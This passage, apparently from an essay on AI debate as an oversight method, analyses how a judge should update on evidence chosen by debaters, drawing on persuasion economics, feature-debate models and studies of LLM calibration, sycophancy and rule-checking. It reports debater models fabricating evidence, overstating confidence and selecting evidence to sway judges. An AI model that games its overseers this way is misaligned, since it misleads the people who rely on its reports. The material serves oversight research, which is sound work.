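Wilf suggested that a judge could check any tree by looking for very strong evidence on both sides, which should seldom occur. If one fact has a probability of 1 in 10,000 under a leak and another has a probability of 1 in 10,000 under an animal origin, the two cancel out, but a very unlikely coincidence has happened whichever origin is true. More likely, one of the figures is wrong. Alexander reduced some of his own ratios because they failed this test, though he added that a virus has many features and a few are bound to look surprising by chance.

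The debate moved Alexander from near 50–50 to 90–10 in favour of an animal origin, while Rootclaim's updated analysis gave a laboratory leak an even higher probability than before. Wilf argued in a reply to Alexander that the conclusion depends almost entirely on whether the market cluster is worth a factor of 10,000 or almost nothing, and that if it is weak, the rest of the evidence clearly favours a leak. Miller would dispute the second claim, but a judge can use Wilf's account to decide which link the two sides should argue about next.

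## What an argument shows when a debater selected it

In the replication debate, the judge took a successful reanalysis at face value, and her credence that the study's result would replicate rose from 0.50 to 0.61. But a debater arguing for replication had chosen that reanalysis. Suppose three teams had reanalysed the data, and the debater would have presented any success it could find. At least one success was nearly certain if the original analysis was sound, but the chance was still 0.49 if it was unsound, assuming the three attempts were independent. When the judge passes these figures up the tree, her credence in replication rises only to 0.56.

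She has to condition on everything she has learned, which includes the fact that the debater chose to present the evidence E. The likelihood ratio she needs is

P(debater presents E | claim is true) / P(debater presents E | claim is false),

and this can be far from the ratio for E alone.

### One favourable result out of five

Suppose a company claims that its new battery outlasts its old one, and a laboratory has run five tests. Each test has a 0.6 probability of a favourable result if the claim is true and 0.4 if it is false, independently of the other tests. The judge initially gives the claim a probability of 0.50.

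| What happens | Probability if the claim is true | Probability if the claim is false | New credence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A run picked at random is favourable | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.60 |
| A debater who would show any favourable run shows one | 0.990 | 0.922 | 0.52 |
| The same debater has none to show | 0.010 | 0.078 | 0.12 |
| Each side shows one run in its favour | 0.912 | 0.912 | 0.50 |

In the second row, the judge learns only that at least one of the five runs was favourable. The probability of that is 1 − 0.4⁵ = 0.990 if the claim is true and 1 − 0.6⁵ = 0.922 if it is false, a ratio of 1.07. She would have learned much more if the debater had stayed silent, because a debater that looks through five runs and finds nothing favourable probably has a bad case.

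When each side shows one run, the judge learns that the five runs didn't all go the same way. That is equally probable whether the claim is true or false, so her probability should stay at 0.50. A judge who ignored how the runs were selected would also stay at 0.50, because one run multiplies the odds by 1.5 and the other divides them by 1.5.

The judge was lucky that the numbers were symmetrical. If the probability of a favourable run is instead 0.9 when the claim is true and 0.6 when it is false, a favourable run multiplies the odds by 1.5 and an unfavourable one divides them by 4. If each side shows one run and the judge takes both at face value, her credence falls to 0.27. The correct figure is 0.31 if there were five runs and 0.47 if there were twenty. It is higher for twenty because even a good battery will usually fail at least once in that many runs. Hearing both sides doesn't correct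 for selection unless the judge also knows how much evidence each side had to choose from. She could ask, and an opponent who can see the same records could correct a false answer.

### Sceptical judges and opposed interests

Economists studied this problem long before anyone proposed AI debate. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, examined the common belief that competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant information. They found that when the parties can prove what they reveal, a sophisticated and well-informed decision-maker may not need competition.

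In the battery tests, if the judge knows there were five runs and lets a debater show as many as it likes, she can treat any run the debater withholds as unfavourable. A debater with three favourable runs then does best to show all three, so the judge learns the full result from one debater.

This fails if the judge doesn't know how many runs there were. Milgrom and Roberts found that competition does not generally protect a decision-maker who is unsophisticated or poorly informed, but it can reduce or remove her need for prior knowledge and scepticism if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. In the battery case, one side would show the three favourable runs and the other would show the two unfavourable ones, so the judge could take all five at face value and correctly reach 0.60.

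AI debaters have opposed interests by design, which is encouraging, but they usually have a length limit too. When each side could show only one run, the judge learned nothing about whether the claim was true, even though the laboratory had recorded three runs for it for every two against.

In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) instead let the persuader choose how evidence is gathered. Their example is a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. He chooses which forensic tests to order and which witnesses to call, but must report the outcome honestly. The judge knows all this. She starts with a credence of 0.3 in guilt and convicts if it reaches 0.5.

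A perfect investigation would lead to a conviction 30% of the time. The prosecutor does better with one that always points to guilt when the defendant is guilty, and also points to guilt in three sevenths of cases when he is innocent. The probability that it points to guilt is

0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6.

Half of the defendants it points to are guilty, so the judge's credence of guilt reaches exactly 0.5 and she convicts. She convicts 60% of defendants while knowing that only 30% are guilty, even though she has reasoned correctly. Her verdicts are right 70% of the time, the same as if she had acquitted everyone.

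The judge's average credence stays at 0.3, since it is 0.5 in 60% of cases and 0 in the rest. Bayes' rule guarantees that the average will equal her starting credence whatever investigation the prosecutor designs. He gains only because the verdict changes at 0.5. If his reward were proportional to her credence, no design would help him, although he would also have no reason to prefer an informative one.

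An AI debater is in the prosecutor's position if it can choose which code to run or which searches to make but has to report the results. If it can instead withhold unfavorable results, the judge has to allow for that too. Kamenica (2019) confines his review of this research to decision-makers who understand how the information was generated. A judge who doesn't know what the debater tried falls outside the theory and could do worse than it predicts.

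An opponent might order the tests that the prosecutor avoided. In *Competition in Persuasion* (2017), Gentzkow and Kamenica found that competition between persuaders can increase or reduce the information revealed. They also found that competitors are sure to reveal at least as much as they would by colluding if each can add, without help, any information the others left out. A debater with 150 words per turn often can't meet that condition.

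### Feature debates

In *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, Vojtěch Kovařík and Ryan Carey use a model they call a feature debate to study a judge who updates correctly on every fact but doesn't consider who chose it.

1. Chance picks a world, which is a list of features with values between 0 and 1. Both debaters see the whole list. The judge knows only how probable each possible world was.
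2. The question has a number between 0 and 1 as its true answer, and the number depends on the features. Each debater states an answer.
3. The debaters take turns revealing the value of one feature at a time, until each has revealed *N*. Chance decides who goes first.
4. The judge's final belief is the average answer she expects given the revealed features.
5. The debater whose answer is closer to that belief wins.

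The debaters never lie about a feature, because the opponent could point out the lie and the judge could check it. A debate is truth-promoting if the true answer always wins when both debaters play as well as possible.

If the answer depends on no more than *N* features, either debater can reveal all of them alone, so the debate is truth-promoting. But if it depends on even one more feature, then for some questions the winning answer can be as wrong as possible.

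Suppose a claim is true only if ten independent features are all present, and each is present with probability 1/2. The judge starts by giving the claim a probability of 1/1,024. If the claim is true and its defender uses nine turns to show her nine of the features, she still gives it only 1/2, provided the other debater avoids mentioning any of the ten. So a claim that needs many premises is hard to defend in a short debate even when it is true.

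Other questions make the judge's belief unstable. Suppose the question is whether an odd number of features are present, and the judge thinks each one is very unlikely. If all of them are present, each one she learns about flips her belief from near certainty in one answer to near certainty in the other. This would rarely happen if her starting probabilities were right, but it could happen often if they were wrong.

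A debater can also stall by revealing a surprising problem with the true answer, even though the problem has an equally surprising solution. The judge's belief in that answer then drops to zero until the opponent uses a turn to reveal the solution. If the solution has several parts, the honest debater needs several turns to answer one turn of stalling.

Kovařík and Carey get better results when the features are independent pieces of evidence, as the battery tests are. Each debater then does best to present its strongest evidence first, and who speaks first doesn't matter. The remaining error comes from evidence that neither side had time to present. Suppose one side has one argument that multiplies the odds by 8, and the other has six arguments that each divide the odds by 2. From a starting credence of 0.50, the judge ends at 0.80 if each side gets one turn, at 0.50 with three turns, and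 at 0.11 with six. The full evidence supports 0.11, so the one-turn debate leads to the wrong verdict.

Since the arguments get weaker, the judge can calculate the most that the rest of the debate could move her. If a debater's latest argument doubled the odds and the debater has two turns left, those turns can multiply the odds by at most four. She can stop early if that isn't enough to change the winner. But she can't tell from this how many weak arguments the debaters won't have time to make, unless she knows how many features matter.

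In the model, the second speaker generally has an advantage because it can respond to what the first has revealed. If reversing the order changes the debaters' scores a lot, the debate is probably far from truth-promoting. Experimenters who run every debate in both orders to cancel the judge's position bias could therefore treat a large difference between the two results as a warning.

A serious objection is that feature debates leave out what was supposed to make debate powerful. In the original proposal, a debater can make a broad claim and the opponent can challenge any part of it. Suppose the question is whether an odd number of 1,024 features are present. In a feature debate, one debater would have to reveal all of them. With broad claims, Alice can say "odd" and state whether each half of the list contains an odd or an even number. Bob says "even", so he must disagree with her about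 at least one half. They then divide that half in the same way, and after ten divisions they disagree about a single feature, which the judge can check.

Kovařík and Carey acknowledge this limitation. They expect debate's success to depend critically on broad claims and the commitments debaters take on by making them. They suggest a model in which the world is a Bayesian network, the question concerns one claim in it, and arguments are statements about other claims. A belief tree is a simple network of this kind. They doubt such networks would be practical for real debates, because the networks are hard to obtain and require a lot of computation.

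Broad claims also require the judge to draw inferences about the debaters. The value of one feature out of 1,024 gives her almost no evidence about whether the total is odd, so she can rule for Alice only by assuming that Bob would not have ended up defending a false statement if his answer had been right.

### Debaters who can say anything

In most real debates, debaters can make claims that the judge cannot check. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* analyses a theoretical judge who hears two such debaters argue a yes-or-no question. She adds up log-likelihood ratios and rules for whichever answer the total favours.

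The analysis makes some strong assumptions. The judge knows how probable every message would be under each answer and can combine the two debaters' contributions by adding them. No message can be infinitely strong. Each debater's only goal is to win, and it faces no penalty for sending a message.

Under these assumptions, competition between debaters doesn't guarantee that the judge will be more accurate. In the worst equilibrium, which economists call babbling, she is wrong as often as she would be without a debate. A debater's chance of winning depends only on what the judge hears, so both debaters may send the same kinds of message whichever answer is right. Every message then has a likelihood ratio of 1, so the judge does best to ignore them all, and neither debater gains by sending something else.

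This doesn't conflict with the experiments in which debate helped. According to the paper, debates can also have informative equilibria, but competition alone doesn't guarantee reaching one. Those experiments also often let debaters present checkable evidence rather than only cheap talk. A debater can present a verified quotation only if the story contains it, and a working counterexample only if the program fails. Such evidence makes some messages easier to send when they are true, as a likelihood ratio above 1 requires.

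The paper recommends collaborative debate, in which both models try to supply information that the judge lacks, and proves that this does at least as well as competitive debate. But the proof compares the worst equilibrium of competitive debate with the best equilibrium of collaborative debate, and it assumes that collaborating debaters want to inform the judge. It therefore gives little evidence about what would happen if developers trained models under each set of rules.

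The experiments are more informative. Models had to find errors in answers written by GPT-4, and their scores gave extra weight to finding every error. Over ten runs, GPT-4o-mini scored 81.0 alone. When it debated Llama-3.1-70B and also acted as the judge, it scored 62.1 after competitive debates and 83.5 after collaborative ones. The competitive debaters often made up evidence or overstated their confidence, and the real judge evidently couldn't ignore such messages as the theoretical judge always could. The models are old, and the judge was the same model as one of the debaters, so the test differs from the intended use of debate, which is to help a judge supervise a more capable system.

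### Arguments that reveal no new fact

Suppose the judge in the replication debate has read the original study, which reports an average rating of 3.48 from 20 people who each gave a whole number. The opponent points out that this average is impossible, because a whole-number total divided by 20 can be 3.45 or 3.50 but not 3.48. The judge should now trust the data much less, even though she already knew both figures.

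Conditionalisation can't explain why the opponent's argument lowers the judge's credence in the data. The standard theory assumes that the judge is logically omniscient, meaning she is certain of every logical truth and has already worked out all the consequences of her beliefs. On that assumption, her credence should have fallen as soon as she read the two figures, and the opponent's argument should have added nothing. Many of the most useful arguments, like this one, point out a consequence of information the judge already has. In the programming debates, the judge had the whole program in front of it, and the critic helped by pointing out what the program would do.

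Philosophers call a related puzzle the problem of old evidence. Astronomers had known for decades that Mercury's orbit drifts in a way that Newton's theory didn't explain. When Einstein showed in 1915 that general relativity accounts for the drift, physicists took this as strong support for his theory. But they were already certain of the drift, and conditionalising on something already certain doesn't change any probabilities.

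Daniel Garber answered in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* (1983) that the physicists had learned a different fact, that the theory (T) entails the drift (E). He treats "T entails E" as a separate claim with its own credence, which can be less than 1 even if the entailment holds. The main constraint is that someone who is certain of both T and "T entails E" must also be certain of E. A person can then conditionalise on the entailment when she discovers it.

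The judge can use the same method for the impossible average. Suppose she thinks an arithmetically impossible figure is 25 times as likely in a study with unsound data as in one with sound data, where a misprint could still produce it. She divides the odds that the data are sound by 25 when she learns that the average is impossible, and her credence that they are sound falls from 0.75 to 0.11.

Garber's method shows that such learning is possible, but it doesn't determine how confident the judge should be in an entailment she hasn't checked. The discovery can raise her credence in the theory but doesn't have to. The method also still assumes that she knows every truth that follows from the meanings of words like "and", "or" and "not", which is a lot to assume for a long argument. And she needs a credence in the entailment before she learns of it, but a good debater will find consequences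 she has never considered, so she would have to revise the tree first, as she did when the opponent raised the possibility of fraud.

*Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues, describes an algorithm that gives a probability to every statement in a formal mathematical language and revises those probabilities as it computes for longer. The probabilities act as prices in a market, where a share in a statement pays 1 if the statement is true. The algorithm has to set prices so that no trader whose strategy can be computed reasonably quickly can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. If it kept underpricing statements of some recognisable kind, a trader could keep profiting by buying them, so the underpricing must eventually stop. This can happen well before anyone has proved the individual statements.

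That gives a principled account of reasonable belief for someone who hasn't worked everything out. But its guarantees apply in the long run, and the price of a particular statement may be inaccurate on any given day. The algorithm is also far too slow for practical use, and it doesn't specify how much a judge should change one of her credences after hearing a single argument chosen by a debater with a stake in the outcome.

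A developer may be able to avoid part of the problem by treating the appearance of an argument as evidence and using past debates to measure its strength. Suppose that, in debates where the answer was known, critics produced an objection that survived the judge's checks for 80% of wrong programs and 10% of right ones. A surviving objection then has a likelihood ratio of 8 against the program. The judge doesn't need logical omniscience to use this figure, which already accounts for critics choosing their best objection. But the figure holds only for similar debaters and problems, and training the debaters would soon make it outdated.

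### Honest opinions and poor incentives

Abram Demski (abramdemski, 2020) argues in *How should AI debate be judged?* that a judge who simply gives her honest opinion may not teach debaters to argue well. In his example, debaters add a list of numbers before a judge who can only add two numbers at a time. They are supposed to split the list in half. One debater states the sum of each half, the other disputes one of the sums, and they repeat this with the disputed half until they reach a pair the judge can check.

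Early in training, both debaters make many mistakes, so an honest judge has little reason to believe what either says about one half of the list. A debater that splits the sum gains almost nothing and gives its opponent more to attack. Catching the opponent in a false statement doesn't help much either, because an unreliable debater may make false statements even when defending the right answer. Suppose debaters make at least one false statement in 60% of debates when their answer is right and in 70% when it is wrong. An honest judge who learns that a debater made a false statement lowers her credence in that debater's answer only from 0.50 to 0.46.

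Late in training, the opposite problem arises. If the debaters choose their answers in turn, the first nearly always takes the right answer and the second has to defend a worse one. A judge who knows this will believe the first debater by default and discount any objection. The first debater then no longer needs to give reasons, and it loses the incentive that made it honest. Demski grants that an honest judge with moderate trust might avoid both problems, but he wants to see an argument for that.

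He also considers two stricter rules. The judge could treat every unanswered statement as true, but that rewards whoever speaks last. She could rule against the first debater to say something she recognises as false, but that encourages debaters to say as little as possible.

In the replies to Demski, Paul Christiano, one of the three researchers who proposed debate in 2018, suggests that the judge should instead assume a debater could have defended any unchallenged statement in the time remaining. If the opponent challenges a statement, the debate moves to that statement and the judge decides the whole debate on it. Christiano points to rules of this kind that OpenAI was already using in experiments, which *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate* describes. Under such rules, a debater that gives reasons beats one that doesn't, and a debater that gives false reasons risks losing if its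 opponent challenges them.

Christiano concedes that the assumption is false at the start of training. He also considers it an open question how much a judge can infer from knowing that a statement would survive a debate of a given length. If debate works, he expects rulings under these rules to eventually match the judge's honest opinion.

Suppose a skilled opponent challenges 90% of false statements and 20% of true ones. The likelihood ratio in favour of an unchallenged statement is then 0.8 / 0.1 = 8. If a poor opponent challenges only 30% of false statements and 20% of true ones, the ratio is 0.8 / 0.7 ≈ 1.14. An honest judge therefore gives almost no credit for unchallenged statements until opponents have become good at challenging false ones. Under Christiano's rule, the judge gives the credit from the start, so opponents have a reason to learn to challenge false statements. The early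 rulings are then unreliable as probabilities, so a developer who wants both an honest probability and a training signal may have to ask the judge for each separately.

Vanessa Kosoy, another researcher who replied, would keep the honest judge and handle early training differently, for instance by first training the debaters on human debates. She would also use yes-or-no questions and assign each debater a side, so that the judge has no reason to expect either of them to be right. Demski agreed that this greatly reduces his concern, but warned that the best answer to a complex question is often "it depends", and that debaters forced to say yes or no may end up arguing about what the question means. They could also end up arguing about what the root claim of a belief tree means, unless its writer has already settled what would make it true.

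## Testing whether a judge updates as probability requires

A developer who asks a judge for honest probabilities has to find out whether they can be trusted. The developer can start by testing the judge on debates whose answers are known. When nobody knows the answers, the developer can still check whether the judge's probabilities are consistent with each other and whether each new argument changes them by the right amount.

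### Scores against known answers

Let *p* be the judge's final credence in a claim, and let *o* be 1 if the claim proves true and 0 if it proves false. The two usual scores are

Brier score = (*p* − *o*)²

logarithmic score = log₂ (the credence given to the actual outcome).

A judge who was certain of the right answer gets a Brier score of 0 and a logarithmic score of 0. Errors raise the Brier score and lower the logarithmic score.

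The logarithmic score, which Michael and colleagues used, and the Brier score both penalize exaggeration. If a judge's real credence is *q* and she reports *p*, her expected Brier score is *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)², which is lowest when *p* = *q*. A judge who says 0.95 when she believes 0.75 adds 0.04 to her expected Brier score.

The Brier and logarithmic scores differ most on confident mistakes. If the judge gives a claim 0.99 and it proves false, her Brier score is 0.98 and her logarithmic score is −6.6. If she had said 0.999, her Brier score would have been only slightly worse, at 0.998, but her logarithmic score would have dropped to −10.0. The logarithmic score suits a belief tree better, because overturning a credence of 0.999 takes contrary evidence about ten times as strong as overturning one of 0.99.

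It also lets the developer score each argument separately. Suppose the result in the replication debate fails to replicate. The judge's credence in that outcome went from 0.500 to 0.387 after the reanalysis, then to 0.716 after the opponent refuted the data. The changes in her score were

log₂ (0.387 / 0.500) = −0.37 and log₂ (0.716 / 0.387) = +0.89,

a total gain of 0.52. One debate can't show that she misjudged the reanalysis, since good evidence sometimes points the wrong way. But if reanalyses lower her score on average over hundreds of debates, she is misreading them.

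A judge's credence may also leave out something she knows. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, asked models for a probability in one conversation and a decision in another. If the probability reflects everything the model knows about the question, then among cases with the same probability, the decision should not help predict the truth. Suppose a judge gives 0.6 to 100 claims, then accepts half of them and rejects the rest. If 75% of the accepted claims and 45% of the rejected ones are true, the verdicts contain information that the credences lack. Yamin and colleagues found such information in models' decisions about medical diagnoses, though only a little in the strongest models. A developer should therefore collect verdicts as well as credences.

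### Coherence across the tree

The credence in the root claim has to fit the credences below it. In the replication tree, the probability of R is 2/3 if the analysis is sound (B) and 0.25 if it isn't, so

P(R) = P(B) × P(R | B) + P(not B) × P(R | not B) = 0.6 × 2/3 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.50.

Potash's test checks a judge's numbers against this formula, and a developer can repeat it after every argument. When the opponent refuted the data, the credence in R fell from 0.61 to 0.28, so the formula required the credence in B to fall from 0.87 to 0.81. A judge who lowers the credence in R but leaves the credence in B unchanged becomes incoherent. People may well do this, since the test of related claims by Carro and colleagues did not establish that judges who change their minds about one claim also revise their belief in related ones.

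AI models give much more coherent probabilities within one conversation than across several. *From Prompts to Posteriors* tested three models on 30 sets of forecasting questions, checking, for example, that a narrow event never gets a higher probability than a broader one that includes it. When the models answered each question in a separate conversation, they broke the rule being tested more than half the time in almost every case. When they answered in a single conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro broke the rules in 10% of the sets and Gemma 4 31B in one set. The models can evidently apply the rules when they see their earlier answers, but their beliefs vary between conversations.

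The other claims in the prompt can also change a model's judgement. In *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) simplified OpenAI's published standards for its models into 57 rules and asked six models whether an AI system's reply broke any of them. Breaking one rule counts as breaking the set, so a judge that finds a violation when it checks one rule alone should also find one when it checks all 57 together.

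Judging rules one at a time often gave different results from judging them together. One reply said that melatonin is generally safe for a ten-year-old and suggested trying it for a few weeks. When Claude Haiku 5.5 saw only the rule against giving regulated advice, it decided that the reply broke it, but when it saw all the rules, it found no violation. Over 500 conversations, the two methods disagreed in roughly 10 to 30% of cases with two rules and 40 to 80% with all 57.

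Some of this increase is unsurprising, because 57 separate checks give 57 chances of a false alarm. If each check had an independent 2% chance of wrongly reporting a violation, 68% of blameless replies would fail at least one. But the models also judged individual rules differently when they listed the verdicts together than when they checked each rule separately. When they listed a verdict for every rule before the overall verdict, the overall verdict nearly always matched the list. The listed verdicts differed significantly from the separate ones for 65 to 79% of the rules, depending on the model, and were almost always more lenient where they differed.

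It isn't obvious whether verdicts are better when the judge is given one rule or the full set. In an example from Liao and colleagues' website, a reply tells a slightly drunk person to take over driving from a much drunker one. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, judged that this broke the rule against encouraging illegal behaviour when given that rule alone, but excused it as safe behaviour when given the full set. The set includes a rule about preventing imminent harm, so a careful person might excuse it too. Liao and colleagues accept that interpreting a rule in light of the others can be legitimate, but they want the rules' writers to state how the rules interact.

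Making the models go through the rules one by one brought the two methods closer for three models and further apart for two. Training worked better. Liao and colleagues trained Gemma 4 31B to match its overall verdicts to its separate ones, which cut disagreement from 70.9% to 37.5% on new conversations. However, if the separate verdicts were too strict, the training would have made the overall verdicts too strict as well. Rewriting the rules to state priorities and exceptions also helped.

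These experiments used verdicts of yes, no or unsure, so they don't show how much a credence would change. But a developer who asks about B alone at the start of a debate and about the whole tree at the end could mistake the effect of the longer list for the effect of the arguments. The judge should see the same list of claims each time.

### Comparing the reported credence with the implied one

A judge can be coherent at every moment and still change her mind by the wrong amount. To check this, the developer asks for the judge's credence before an argument, the probability of the evidence if the claim is true and if it is false, and her credence afterwards. The answers should satisfy

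log (odds after) − log (odds before) = log (likelihood ratio).

In the replication debate, R rose from 0.50 to 0.61 based on the judge's figures for B1. If she had reported 0.80 instead, either that number or one of the earlier ones would have to be wrong.

*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2025) applies this test to language models that had not yet been trained as assistants. The researchers read each probability from a separate copy of the model, using its predictions of the next words. In one example, a speaker's favourite author is either Shakespeare or Jane Austen, and the evidence is that the speaker prefers "social observers". The full test had 6,460 cases.

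All the models did better than chance, and larger models generally did better than smaller ones. The correlation between the expected and actual changes ranged from 0.48 for the smallest GPT-2 model to 0.74 for a Qwen 2.5 model with about 15 billion parameters. The Qwen model's changes were in the right direction 76% of the time.

A judge who always moves exactly half as far as she should has a correlation of 1, so a high correlation can coexist with a serious fault. All the models moved too little. On average, the Qwen model's log-odds changed by 0.48 for each unit they should have changed, so it treated a likelihood ratio of 10 roughly as if it were 3. Imran and colleagues don't know why. Errors in measuring the likelihoods would make the changes look too small even if the model updated perfectly, so the true shortfall may be smaller. The models tested were far smaller than today's best.

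The test is too easy if the evidence is nearly conclusive. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) reports that the credences of GPT-4o and Claude were close to those implied by their own priors and likelihoods. But 99.0% of GPT-4o's likelihood ratios and 95.6% of Claude's were infinite, which happens when a model assigns the evidence zero probability under one of the hypotheses. Bayes' rule then requires certainty whatever the prior was, so the result is little evidence of how well the models update on arguments with a ratio of 2 or 3, which is probably the strength of most arguments in a debate.

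The test is also useful for studying sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the person it is talking to. *BASIL* (2025) studies it by comparing a model's reported credences with the ones Bayes' rule implies. A judge that gives way to an insistent debater would show the same kind of gap between its reported credences and the implied ones.

### True, conflicting and irrelevant evidence

Even without numerical likelihoods, a developer can check whether the judge moves in the right direction. Supporting evidence should raise a credence, contrary evidence should lower it and irrelevant evidence should leave it alone. Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, gave two OpenAI models questions with different kinds of evidence and asked how confident they were in their answers. These are GPT-4o's results on 200 science questions:

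| Evidence | Confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.5% | 73.0% |
| A correct explanation | 98.6% | 91.5% |
| A correct explanation with false sentences added | 97.7% | 90.5% |
| The right answer reached by guesswork | 90.2% | 88.0% |
| An explanation of something else | 86.1% | 70.0% |
| A false explanation | 87.5% | 67.5% |

The correct explanation had the right effect. But the irrelevant one lowered confidence about as much as the false one, and adding false sentences to the correct explanation made hardly any difference. A debater might therefore be able to lower such a judge's confidence by filling its turns with irrelevant material.

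On mathematical word problems, false explanations raised the older model GPT-3.5's confidence from 74% to 93% while its accuracy fell from 7.8% to 2.3%.

These results don't show exactly how far the models departed from Bayes' rule, because each model stated its confidence in whichever answer it gave. If a false explanation persuades a model to change its answer, high confidence in the new answer may be a reasonable response to what it has read. A debate judge should state its credence in one fixed claim, which avoids this problem.

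### Updating over many pieces of evidence

Small errors can build up over a debate. *From Prompts to Posteriors* tests long sequences of updates with an invented science, in which eight fictional kinds of protein give different results in six experiments. The model receives the starting probabilities and everything it needs to calculate the likelihoods. It then chooses experiments and updates its credences as the results arrive. A program that calculates exact Bayesian updates does the same task.

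None of the five models tested without step-by-step reasoning updated accurately. Their final probability for the correct protein was at least 30 percentage points lower than the program's. With reasoning switched on, the three models that supported it came close to the exact answer, and Gemma 4 31B did as well as the program. The remaining errors were mostly arithmetic mistakes.

A harder version had no exact formula, so the models needed to run a simulation. When they couldn't run one, they sometimes reported made-up results. When Gemini 2.5 Pro could run code, it wrote a working simulation, and its results matched the program's.

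The paper also used twenty questions, a game in which a player identifies an animal by asking yes-or-no questions. Here the models had to supply their own likelihoods. With reasoning, Gemma 4 31B stayed mostly consistent with its own likelihoods for up to ten answers, but a three-round debate could easily contain more than ten arguments.

Current reasoning models can therefore apply Bayes' rule well when the likelihoods are given or easy to judge, such as whether a dog barks. A debate judge has a harder task because it must estimate likelihoods that are neither, such as how often a poor analysis survives a preregistered reanalysis.

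A developer can also train a model to update. *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) studied models that recommend one of three flights, see which one the user wanted, and try again, for five rounds. To do well, a model has to infer how much the user cares about price, departure time, duration and stops. One copy of Gemma 2 9B was trained on the users' choices. Another was trained on the recommendations of a Bayesian program, which were sometimes wrong because the program was still learning the user's preferences.

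The copy trained on the program agreed with it 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the copy trained on real choices. This comparison favours the first copy, since the program was its target. The two copies' errors are more informative. When the first copy disagreed with the program, it gave 52% probability to the program's second choice and only 17% to its last. When the other copy disagreed, it gave them 48% and 26%, so its mistakes were less reasonable.

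Tsvilodub and colleagues also estimated each copy's beliefs about the user from its internal activity. The copy trained on real choices had useful information about the user that it didn't use in its recommendations. A judge trained only on which debater was right might have the same weakness. Training it on correctly calculated credences might work better, but a developer can calculate those only when the likelihoods are known, as in an artificial task. Nobody seems to have tested whether a judge that learned to update correctly on such a task would also do so in debates.

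### The expected credence after an argument

Before the reanalysis, the judge gives B1 a probability of 0.62. If B1 proves true, her credence in R will rise from 0.50 to 0.613. This determines where her credence must go if B1 proves false:

0.62 × 0.613 + 0.38 × *x* = 0.50, so *x* = 0.316.

As in the prosecutor example, her possible later credences must average to her present one. If she expected to become more confident in R on average, she would have reason to be more confident now.

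This is easy to test with an AI judge because the developer can try both outcomes. One copy reads a transcript in which the effect survives reanalysis, and another reads one in which it doesn't. Suppose their credences in R end at 0.613 and 0.45. The average is

0.62 × 0.613 + 0.38 × 0.45 = 0.55,

which is more than 0.50. A debater could then raise this judge's credence in R, on average, just by ordering reanalyses and reporting every result honestly.

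The test also catches a judge who forgets that a debater selected the evidence. In the battery example, a debater looks through five test runs and shows a favourable one if it can. The judge should assign probability 0.956 to seeing one. If she treats it as a run picked at random, her credence rises from 0.50 to 0.60. Even if her credence fell to zero when the debater showed nothing, her average credence would be 0.956 × 0.60 = 0.57, which is higher than the 0.50 she started with.

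He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, developed a version that works on ordinary questions, without alternative transcripts. They record a model's belief before and after it reasons about many questions, then fit a straight line:

change in belief = *M* × earlier belief + constant.

The slope *M* is called the Martingale Score, after the martingale, a sequence whose expected next value is its present value. It should be close to zero. If it is 0.1, the change in a belief that starts at 0.9 is, on average, 0.04 higher than the change in one that starts at 0.5. A positive score means that the model tends to move further towards the side it already favoured, which He and colleagues call belief entrenchment.

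The researchers tested six models on forecasting questions, contested opinions from an online forum, and conference decisions to accept or reject papers. GPT-4o read the models' reasoning and estimated their beliefs. When the models reasoned alone, 51 of the 54 scores were positive. The average score was 0.037 for forecasts, 0.086 for paper decisions and 0.103 for opinions.

The models also debated copies of themselves. None of the 18 scores for debates about forecasts differed significantly from zero, but 11 of the 18 for paper decisions did, and one reached 0.25. Some scores as far from zero as −0.09 were not significant, so the measurements must have been imprecise, and the results don't show that debate fixed the problem for forecasts.

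A positive Martingale Score doesn't always mean that the judge updated badly, because her starting credences may have been wrong. Suppose she gives a credence of 0.6 to each claim in a group where 80% are true, and 0.4 to each claim in a group where 20% are true. If she then learns the truth about every claim, her average credence rises to 0.8 in the first group and falls to 0.2 in the second. Her score would be strongly positive even though she updated perfectly, because her starting credences were too cautious. The test with two transcripts avoids this problem because it uses the judge's own probability for each outcome.

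Another version of the test gives the model no new evidence. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) tracks a model's predictions as the model reads its own earlier outputs. Reading them shouldn't change its beliefs on average. The paper cites earlier experiments with simple random data in which language models didn't meet this requirement.

### Debaters who both expect to win

Debaters can fail these tests too. Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, ran 60 policy debates among ten models. After writing each of its three speeches, each debater privately estimated its chance of winning. The average estimate was 72.9% after the opening speeches and 83.3% after the last ones. In 61.7% of the debates, both sides' final estimates were 75% or more.

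Only one side can win, so the two sides' confidence in winning should average 50%. In any one debate, both might reasonably be above 50%, because each has just written a speech without seeing the opponent's latest one. But this can't explain a high average over many debates, or a rise from one round to the next.

Prasad and Nguyen then had models debate copies of themselves. The models' average confidence that they would win rose from 64.1% to 75.2%. When they told the models that their chance of winning was exactly 50%, the average started at 50.0% but still rose to 57.1%.

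The models date from 2025 or earlier, and a debater told to win may state high confidence as part of its role. Either way, a judge shouldn't treat a debater's confidence as evidence. The developer should also use a fresh copy of the model as the judge, since a copy that has just argued for a side may have become more confident in that side.

### Why a coherent judge can still be wrong

A judge might give R a credence of 0.5 and think each argument is as probable if R is true as if R is false. She would learn nothing from the arguments and stay at 0.5, but her probabilities would all be consistent with one another, so she would pass every test that doesn't use known answers.

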